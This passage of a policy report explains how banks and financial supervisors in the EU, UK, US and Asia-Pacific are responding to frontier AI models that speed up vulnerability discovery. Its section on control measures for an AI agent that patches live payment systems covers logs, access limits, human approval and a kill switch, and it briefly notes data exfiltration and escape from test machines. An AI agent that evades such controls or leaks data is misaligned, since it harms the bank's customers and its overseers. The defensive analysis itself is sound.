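The bank with the faulty payment gateway could use the same model in two ways. It could have the model search a copy of its own code and report flaws, or it could let an agent install patches on live payment systems, including the gateway's seven servers. The technology is equally sophisticated in both cases, but the second use is much riskier under the OCC's criteria. A false report from the search wastes a few hours, while a faulty patch could stop wage payments or send money that the bank can't recover.

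Crisanto and colleagues recommend four controls that are useful here. They suit the two uses differently:

| Control | Model that reports flaws in a copy | Agent that patches live systems | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Files read, commands run and flaws reported | Every command, with the software version before and after, stored where the agent can't change it | Almost none for the agent; some staff time to review |
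| Limits on access | No live data, no live systems and no open internet connection | Only named servers, and only patches that the supplier has signed and the bank has tested; no power to move money or change its own permissions | Days or weeks to set up; some delay whenever a case falls outside the limits |
| Human approval | None for each step; an engineer confirms each flaw before anyone changes the code | An engineer approves each patch before it reaches a live system | None for the search; minutes to days for a patch |
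| A way to stop | Shut down the test machines | A switch outside the agent's control, a way back to the old version, and staff who can take over | None until someone uses it, apart from regular practice |

The search can run all night with little supervision, but it needs strict limits on its connections because it combines what security specialists call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to material that an outsider may have written, and a way to send data out. The bank can't remove the access to private data, and avoiding outside material would mean skipping open-source components, which would make the search much less useful. The bank can, however, close most routes for sending data out by blocking every outgoing connection except the one to the AI company. The remaining risks are a leak at the AI company or an escape from the test machines.

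For the agent that installs patches, human approval is likely to cost the most time. Approval is worth a wait of w days if it reduces the expected loss from outages by more than the wait adds to the expected loss from a breach:

Δp · D > h · w · L

Δp is the reduction in the chance of an outage. As in the earlier example on testing, a breach costs L = $100 million, an outage costs D = $20 million, and the daily chance that a dangerous flaw is exploited is h = 2%. Suppose the supplier releases a patch at 6 p.m. on a Friday, automatic tests take two hours, and installation takes one.

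| Who approves | Time until the patch is in place | Expected breach loss | Reduction in outage risk needed to justify the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 hours | $0.25m | None |
| An engineer on call, within 30 minutes | 3.5 hours | $0.29m | 0.2 percentage points |
| An engineer who returns on Monday at 8 a.m. | 63 hours | $5.25m | 25 percentage points |

Having an engineer on call to approve patches is worthwhile if it prevents one outage in about 480 patches. Waiting until Monday for approval can't be worthwhile, because it would have to reduce the outage risk by more than the 10% chance that even an untested patch had in the earlier example. Most of the harm from requiring approval therefore comes from having nobody available to give it. For a flaw that attackers are unlikely to use soon, with a daily chance of 0.05%, waiting over the weekend would need to reduce the outage risk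 by only 0.6 percentage points, so approval can wait until Monday.

The calculation assumes that the engineer examines the patch. According to StationLM's summary, Hsu warned that constant requests for approval cause fatigue and a false sense of security, and he preferred to build limits into the agent's design. An engineer who approves a hundred patches a week without reading them delays each one without preventing any mistakes. The bank could let the agent patch office computers on its own and reserve the engineer's review for payment systems.

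Having a human on the loop is a compromise for the gateway. The agent patches one of the seven servers while an engineer watches whether payments still go through, then moves on to the others unless the engineer stops it. If a bad patch makes the gateway reject payments, the engineer will see the rejections within minutes and can restore the old version. But if the patch makes the gateway pay out wrong sums, the money may be gone before anyone notices. The bank could hold large payments from the first server for a few minutes, which would delay some customers' payments but give the engineer time to act.

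Stopping the agent also has to leave the gateway in a safe state. If the engineer stops the agent after it has updated three of the seven servers, the bank has two versions running at once, and they may handle the same order differently. The staff then have to finish the installation by hand or return the three servers to the old version. They should practise both during a quiet weekend, because after months of leaving the work to the agent they may have forgotten how.

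## What finance ministries and supervisors ask of banks

Few authorities have written new rules because of frontier models. Crisanto and colleagues compared responses in the EU and ten countries and territories up to September 2026, and found that authorities relied mainly on existing requirements for banks. Authorities want banks to carry out these requirements faster. They expect boards to decide sooner, engineers to install patches sooner, and banks to be able to restore services sooner after a successful attack.

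Supervisors can reuse the existing standards because those standards apply regardless of who finds a flaw or how. The Basel Committee, which writes the global rules on bank capital, expects banks to identify their critical operations, map what those operations depend on and regularly test their resilience. The FSB expects boards to set clear goals for recovering from cyber incidents and to check whether the bank meets them. A rule about one model would also have quickly become outdated, since anyone could download a rough equivalent of Mythos within months.

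Such general standards fall short because they rarely specify how quickly a bank must install patches. A bank that takes three days to install a patch and one that takes 43 can both have a documented patching policy. Supervisors now want banks to be like the first, but examiners mostly have to judge case by case whether a bank patches fast enough.

Authorities also don't require banks to use frontier models for defence. Crisanto and colleagues write that firms may need to consider how such tools fit into their plans, but shouldn't expect AI to make up for neglected basic security.

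### The ECB's letter of July 2026

The ECB has made the most specific request. On 7 July the chair of its supervisory board, Claudia Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, asked the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly to send in an action plan by 31 October. Each plan should contain concrete measures, the money and staff for them, the people responsible and a timetable. It should cover six areas:

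1. protecting the systems that outsiders can reach;
2. finding and patching flaws faster and in larger numbers;
3. monitoring networks more closely, with the help of AI;
4. checking that budgets, staff, training and suppliers are adequate;
5. adding layers of defence and replacing outdated systems;
6. improving recovery, crisis management and the sharing of information.

The first four are urgent, and the last two will take longer. The bank with the faulty payment gateway could start its plan with a complete list of the servers that run the program, including the forgotten seventh. The gateway would be among the first systems to repair because it accepts files from customers. The bank would also check that its contract with the software company covers emergency changes, as Buch wants supplier contracts to do. Buch also asks banks to review their risk limits, including those related to more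 frequent patching. The board might decide, for example, that no critical flaw in an outward-facing system goes unfixed for more than three days, a figure invented for this example.

Buch presents the request for a plan as in line with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is binding EU law. The detailed measures in the letter's annex are only "for consideration", so a bank can choose others. It must then discuss its choice with its joint supervisory team, the group of ECB and national examiners that oversees the bank and will monitor its progress. Ignoring the request would be risky, because the ECB can require changes.

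Buch also tells banks to deal promptly with weaknesses that supervisors had already found. This may be the most useful request in the letter, since nobody needs a frontier model to find them. She also suggests, less obviously, that banks consider whether their lending policies still reflect the changing risks. Buch doesn't explain why, but a company that a cyberattack could bankrupt is a riskier borrower than it appears from its accounts.

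Five weeks after the deadline, the ECB was still reviewing the plans, and banks were waiting to learn how theirs compared with others. In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for the euro area's finance ministers on 9 November, the ECB said it was assessing the plans and would share good practices with the industry. Buch said much the same in a speech in Paris on 7 December, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. The plans are only promises, so whether banks' repair times fall will be a better measure of the letter's effect.

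### The annual review and the priorities for 2027–29

The ECB published the results of its annual review of banks on 19 November. Finanza.com's *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026) reports that all 108 banks had enough capital to pass, but that 92% had weaknesses in digital security, outside suppliers or controls on IT systems. Walker reported the same share, which amounts to about 99 banks.

The 92% figure, which comes from press accounts of the review, includes any bank with a weakness in at least one of the three areas, so it doesn't mean that attackers could break into 99 banks. Walker's other figure, that nearly three quarters of the lenders received poor scores, is more worrying because it gives some indication of how serious the weaknesses are. The ECB was still reading the new action plans ten days before it published the results, so the review can hardly reflect them. It is better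 evidence of why the ECB wanted the plans than of whether they work.

A bank may need years to replace an old payment system, whereas a bank with too little capital can sell shares or keep more of its profits, and the ECB can measure the result. According to Finanza.com, the ECB told banks they need adequate and continuous investment in security over several years.

The ECB published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) on the same day as an announcement whose title gives financial and operational resilience as the focus of those priorities (ECB, 2026). Such priorities guide what supervisors examine and don't create new legal duties, but a bank with a poor score should expect questions about its technology for the next three years.

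### DORA, the law behind the letter

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, according to Mondaq. It sets common duties for banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to identify, manage and monitor their technology risks. For banks, the main practical effect is that the law requires a patching process, an inventory of systems and a tested way to recover.

DORA also lets EU authorities designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial sector and oversee it directly. They had designated 19 by the end of 2025 (Sikder, 2026, *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*). Direct oversight helps because a single bank, as one customer among thousands, has little influence over a large cloud company. But the authorities published the list almost five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it can't reflect how much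 banks have come to depend on AI companies since.

Three EU authorities, together called the ESAs, oversee these suppliers: one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets. They also issued a joint statement on 31 July. It encourages firms to adjust how they prevent, detect and manage attacks, according to a summary by EIOPA, the insurance and pensions authority (*ESA Statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). The ESAs want firms and supervisors to use the statement as a basis for discussion, according to EIOPA (2026), and it has no deadline. Its main use is to bring the approaches of supervisors in 27 countries closer together, so that an insurer in one country and a bank in another don't face conflicting requests.

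Some national supervisors have gone further in changing their own work. Germany's BaFin has set up a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than a full review, according to Crisanto and colleagues. This is sensible because, although a long inspection gives a fuller picture, attackers may have better tools by the time the inspectors finish their report.

### The United Kingdom

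The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued their joint statement on 15 May, nearly two months before the ECB's letter. They said that firms "need to take action" and should repair flaws more quickly, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate. They also said that boards should understand the risks well enough to set a direction, and that firms should know which outside programs and services they have built into their networks, replace systems that suppliers no longer support, and consider whether they have suitable insurance.

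A footnote in the statement on the FCA's website adds that the authorities don't intend to introduce new expectations. The statement also sets no deadline and doesn't ask firms to submit a plan. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, nevertheless reads it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. This seems right, because if a rule requires a firm to manage its cyber risk adequately and attackers become more capable, the same defences may no longer be adequate, even if the rule hasn't changed. A British bank that suffers a breach could have trouble arguing that it had no warning.

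The FCA followed this in September with a review of how firms were preparing, written especially for small and medium-sized firms. Firms told the regulator that the value of a frontier model depended less on the model than on the tools, checks and access limits around it, and on people who know which systems matter. Some had begun with small trials to find out where repairs get delayed before searching more widely. This approach is useful for a small bank. If a trial on one program produces 30 real flaws and the bank's approval process can handle only five changes a week, the bank learns that it should fix the approval process first.

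The review ends with questions for firms to ask themselves, such as whether they can tell a plausible flaw from one an attacker could actually use, and whether their key suppliers are ready for more patches. The FCA says that this review, too, introduces no new rules, guidance or expectations.

British regulators may still set firmer requirements. UK Finance (2026), the trade association for British banks, wrote in July that the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority would consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. A consultation lets banks object to a proposal before it becomes a rule, so any new requirement will take a while to apply.

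### The United States

Crisanto and colleagues list no US counterpart to the ECB's letter. The Treasury has called banks together and warned them, and the president's executive order offers them help in finding and patching flaws. The OCC's November framework guides its examiners but sets no rules for banks.

Bowman of the Federal Reserve has argued that supervisors should tailor oversight to each bank. She told Congress in June that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of vulnerabilities, including in banking. But she wants supervisors to talk regularly with banks of all sizes, review their own approach based on what the industry tells them, and let each bank adopt AI in a way that suits its business and management.

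A small bank that buys nearly all its software can't patch most of it without its suppliers, and carrying out a plan written for JPMorgan Chase would use up the time of the bank's few technical staff.

Tailoring makes most sense for how a bank organises its security and proves it to examiners, but much less for how quickly it repairs a system that anyone on the internet can reach. Attackers don't spare small banks, and a small bank may run the same gateway as thirty-nine others. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) points out that the weakest link may affect the stability of the whole system.

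New York State's financial supervisor, the Department of Financial Services, has issued guidance that sets out additional measures for organisations to consider in a "heightened cyber security threat environment". Several things can create such an environment, including the release of a frontier model that materially changes the risks. The measures include giving attackers fewer ways in, detecting them sooner and preparing to recover. Because the guidance is not tied to a particular model, the department can use it again when the next one appears. The disadvantage is that the heightened state may never end. Buch calls the change in Europe a long-term shift, and measures that a bank can sustain for a month may exhaust its staff over several years.

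### Asia-Pacific and Canada

The table compares the requests that Crisanto and colleagues describe in five other places. They mention no deadline for any of them.

| Place and authority | What the authority asks of banks | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong: Monetary Authority | Review defences on the assumption that attacks come at machine speed and scale; include AI-driven attacks in resilience programmes; improve response and recovery | Supervisory circular, June |
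| Singapore: Monetary Authority | Work with the authority to share uses of AI in defence and develop guidance on detecting, preventing and responding to attacks | Joint taskforce with the banks' association |
| Japan: Financial Services Agency and Bank of Japan | Take short-term measures against the changing threat; patch faster and prepare better for incidents | Joint formal request, and remarks by the responsible minister |
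| Australia: APRA and ASIC, the markets regulator | Act now; patch faster, reduce the number of ways in, and test whether key controls still work | Letters in April and May; checklist for boards in August |
| Canada: Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) | Give boards timely information on how faster attacks affect prevention, detection, response and recovery | Bulletins on technology risk |

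These requests overlap a great deal but have different starting points. OSFI starts with what the board knows, on the reasonable view that directors can't approve spending on a problem they haven't heard about. ASIC wants cyber defences to be "demonstrably effective", so having them isn't enough. For example, a bank with a tool that detects intruders can still miss them if nobody reads its alerts at night.

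Hong Kong's request is probably the hardest to meet. A bank that assumes attacks will come at machine speed may find that its emergency plan depends on a meeting that takes two hours to convene. It would then have to decide in advance which systems its security staff may shut down without approval. Singapore's approach puts less immediate pressure on banks, but guidance they have helped write may suit their systems better.

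### Assuming that some attacks succeed

Nearly all these authorities want banks to put more effort into recovery, which works however an intruder got in. Buch's annex recommends that banks assume attackers will get through their outer defences, partly because models may find zero-days.

Simple arithmetic also favours it. If a bank suffers a successful attacks a year and takes R hours to restore its services after each one, its expected downtime is

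a · R

hours a year. Suppose one attack succeeds every five years (a = 0.2) and recovery takes 48 hours, which gives 9.6 hours a year. If attacks become three times as frequent and the bank can't stop the extra ones, its expected downtime rises to 28.8 hours. It can get back to 9.6 hours by restoring its services in 16 hours instead of 48.

The first task after an attack is to keep critical services running. In the gateway case, staff might enter the largest employers' wage files by hand while the gateway is off. The bank needs to decide beforehand which services are critical, because it won't be able to keep everything running. The global standard-setter for insurance asks firms to set "impact tolerances", or limits on the disruption to a service that they will accept. A bank might decide that wages can be one day late and a monthly customer report three weeks late.

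Restoring the data is harder. Suppose the attacker broke in on 1 March and added small false payments to the records until the bank noticed on 21 March. The bank keeps daily backups for two weeks, so even the oldest contains false payments and perhaps a hidden way for the attacker to get back in. A monthly copy from 28 February is clean if the bank stored it where nobody on the network could change it, but it lacks three weeks of real payments.

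The bank then has to work in a certain order:

1. It cuts off the intruder's access and keeps copies of the affected machines as evidence.
2. It rebuilds the seven servers from software it knows to be genuine and closes the route the attacker used. If there is no patch yet, staff check every order with two amounts by hand.
3. It loads the February data and adds the missing payments, comparing them with records outside the bank, such as those of the payment system and its customers.
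4. It reopens the gateway for a few customers and checks the totals before letting in the rest.

If the bank skips the second step, the attacker can return the same evening, and without the comparison in the third, the bank may put the false payments back into its own records. Supervisors want banks to practise because both mistakes are easy to make when thousands of people are waiting for their wages.

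Recovery can't make stolen customer data secret again or bring back money that has left the country. It also does little against a spy who changes nothing and hopes to go unnoticed. A bank still needs prevention and monitoring for those cases.

### Exercises and stress tests

Authorities use two main kinds of test. In threat-led penetration testing, specialists attack a bank the way real criminals or spies would, to see how far they get and whether anyone notices. A cyber stress test examines how the bank would keep operating and recover after an attack has succeeded. In its warning, the ESRB mentions both and suggests that authorities consider more cooperation in addition to these tests.

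The ECB published the results of its first cyber stress test in 2024, a week after CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupted companies around the world. The results showed "room for improvement", including in how banks would keep their business running after a hack, according to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024). In the letter of July 2026, Buch still listed that test among the sources of findings that banks had to resolve. This suggests that at least some banks have been slow to fix recovery weaknesses that the supervisor pointed out.

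The 2024 results say little about attacks with the models of late 2026, and the newer plans mostly concern tests still to come. Buch's letter recommends exercises on four kinds of event, each of which tests something different:

- **Many fast attacks at once** test whether staff can decide quickly enough and in what order to act.
- **A zero-day that affects much of the bank** tests whether it can run without the affected program, since it can't patch it.
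- **Ransomware or deliberate destruction** tests whether the backups are clean and complete.
- **The failure of a supplier or cloud service** tests whether the bank can continue without a company it doesn't control.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority is developing a new framework with the industry for testing how banks respond and recover. The ESAs want firms to prepare for several systems to fail at once, PostTrade 360 reports. Recovery plans often depend on other systems still working. The invented bank's plan for the gateway assumes that staff can log in, call the software company and read the backup. If the same attack has disabled the login system, the plan fails at the first step.

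Exercises on paper are cheaper and safer than real ones, but they don't reveal recovery problems. A manager can say in a meeting that the bank would restore a backup in six hours. Staff would have to restore it on spare machines to discover that it takes 30 hours, or that the password was on a server the exercise assumes is lost. Authorities could get better evidence by asking banks to report measured recovery times, which supervisors could compare from year to year.

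### Does regulation slow the repairs?

Banks complain that they can't patch as fast as supervisors want because of rules the same supervisors enforce. The ESRB partly agrees, writing that the required procedures for changing, testing and validating systems keep them stable but may also slow defensive measures. In its warning, it lists regulatory obligations, operational needs and dependence on others as constraints on defenders.

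The Institute of International Finance has called for more tolerance of planned downtime, and banks' incentives support that call. A bank that closes its gateway for two hours on a Tuesday afternoon to install an urgent patch causes an outage that customers notice at once. If it waits until Sunday, customers probably notice nothing, and the added risk goes unseen unless an attacker exploits the flaw. A supervisor who criticises every outage equally therefore encourages banks to wait.

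An invented timetable for one patch shows where the time may go:

| Step | Ordinary patch | Emergency patch |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the flaw | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Wait for approval | 4 days, until the weekly meeting | 1 hour, by telephone |
| Test the patch | 2 days | 6 hours |
| Wait for a quiet period | 5 days, until the weekend | None |
| Install the patch | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 12 days and 2 hours | 11 hours |

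In the ordinary case, nine of the twelve days are spent waiting. The bank could eliminate that wait and still test for two full days. If real banks resemble this one, they have less need to choose between speed and testing than it appears, and the institute's proposal deals with the largest single delay. However, customers still can't send payments during a planned outage, so the proposal suits a gateway with an alternative route better than a payment system without one.

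Supervisors keep the procedures because banks that do less testing risk outages, as the ESRB notes in its warning. The British authorities want firms to make repairs faster while limiting "the operational risks from doing so". Buch asks for procedures that allow rapid changes, depending on the risk, while keeping systems stable. Neither the letter nor the British statement sets a minimum testing time, so both leave room for an emergency route like the one in the table.

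So far, supervisors have mostly offered relief from their own demands on banks' time. The ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It will also consider, case by case, changing the dates of inspections, or of fixes it had requested in less urgent areas, where these take up many of the same technical staff. This gives engineers more time to work on patches for now, but banks must still complete the questionnaire in February, when they may have at least as many patches to handle. The relief also doesn't reduce the time needed to test each patch.

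There is little evidence that regulation is the main cause of slow repairs. The ESRB gives no estimate of the delay. Verizon's median repair time of 43 days comes from organisations across all industries, most of which have no bank supervisor. Old systems, missing inventories and too few staff slow companies down whether or not anyone regulates them. The ESAs consider DORA and the EU's AI Act a solid foundation, but they worry about the speed and scale of the new tools (ESMA, *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks*, 2026).

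Banks could strengthen their case by publishing how long each step takes and which rule requires it. Supervisors could then remove specific delays without giving up the testing. Until banks publish this, supervisors would do better to keep the tests, cut the waiting, and treat a short, announced outage for an urgent patch more leniently than one caused by a bank's neglect.

### What banks cannot do themselves

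Even a bank that follows all this advice depends on suppliers to patch their software and on AI developers' decisions about which models to release. In its warning, the ESRB says that efforts by single institutions are insufficient and calls on AI companies, software makers, open-source maintainers and authorities to act together.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell digital products in the EU to build in security and deal with vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product. In the case of the bank with the gateway, this should make it harder for the software company to ignore a reported flaw. But the act won't apply fully until December 2027, 20 months after Mythos, so banks will lack its full protection for most of the period that the ESRB considers most dangerous.

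In a speech on 14 July, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for stronger international coordination on recovery and on testing frontier models before their release. If a test before release shows that a model can write working exploits, the developer can still add safeguards, limit access or give software makers time to prepare. After release, these measures may come too late, especially for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

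Coordination matters because a test in one country protects the others only if developers everywhere take part. If Britain finds a model dangerous but the developer releases it elsewhere, attackers can still use it against British banks. Countries could also divide the work, since realistic tests can take months to build. British and US government testers have already worked together on Kimi K3.

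Testing has weaknesses too. Results go out of date when someone gives the same model better tools, and a test can't cover everything a model might do. Somebody also has to decide what happens after a bad result. If the developer is allowed to release the model anyway, the test does little more than warn banks, though even a few weeks' notice would let them finish urgent repairs and have extra staff ready.

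Governments differ on how much they require of AI developers, and the countries with the most powerful developers do not currently impose the strongest legal duties. The US executive order requires no licence or clearance before a model is released. The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and these can apply to a foreign company that offers its model in the EU. The European Commission plans to have its own capacity to evaluate models' cyber abilities in 2027, and will work with the EU's cybersecurity agency on a secure platform for testing AI.

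International bodies can narrow this gap only by persuasion. The ECB says it is promoting coordination in the G7, the Basel Committee and the FSB. The FSB had warned of sharply higher cyber risk before its August letter to the G20, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models*. That letter put the matter before the finance ministers of the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based. But the letter does not bind them, and finance ministers rarely control AI policy at home, so they would have to persuade their own governments to have models tested before release.
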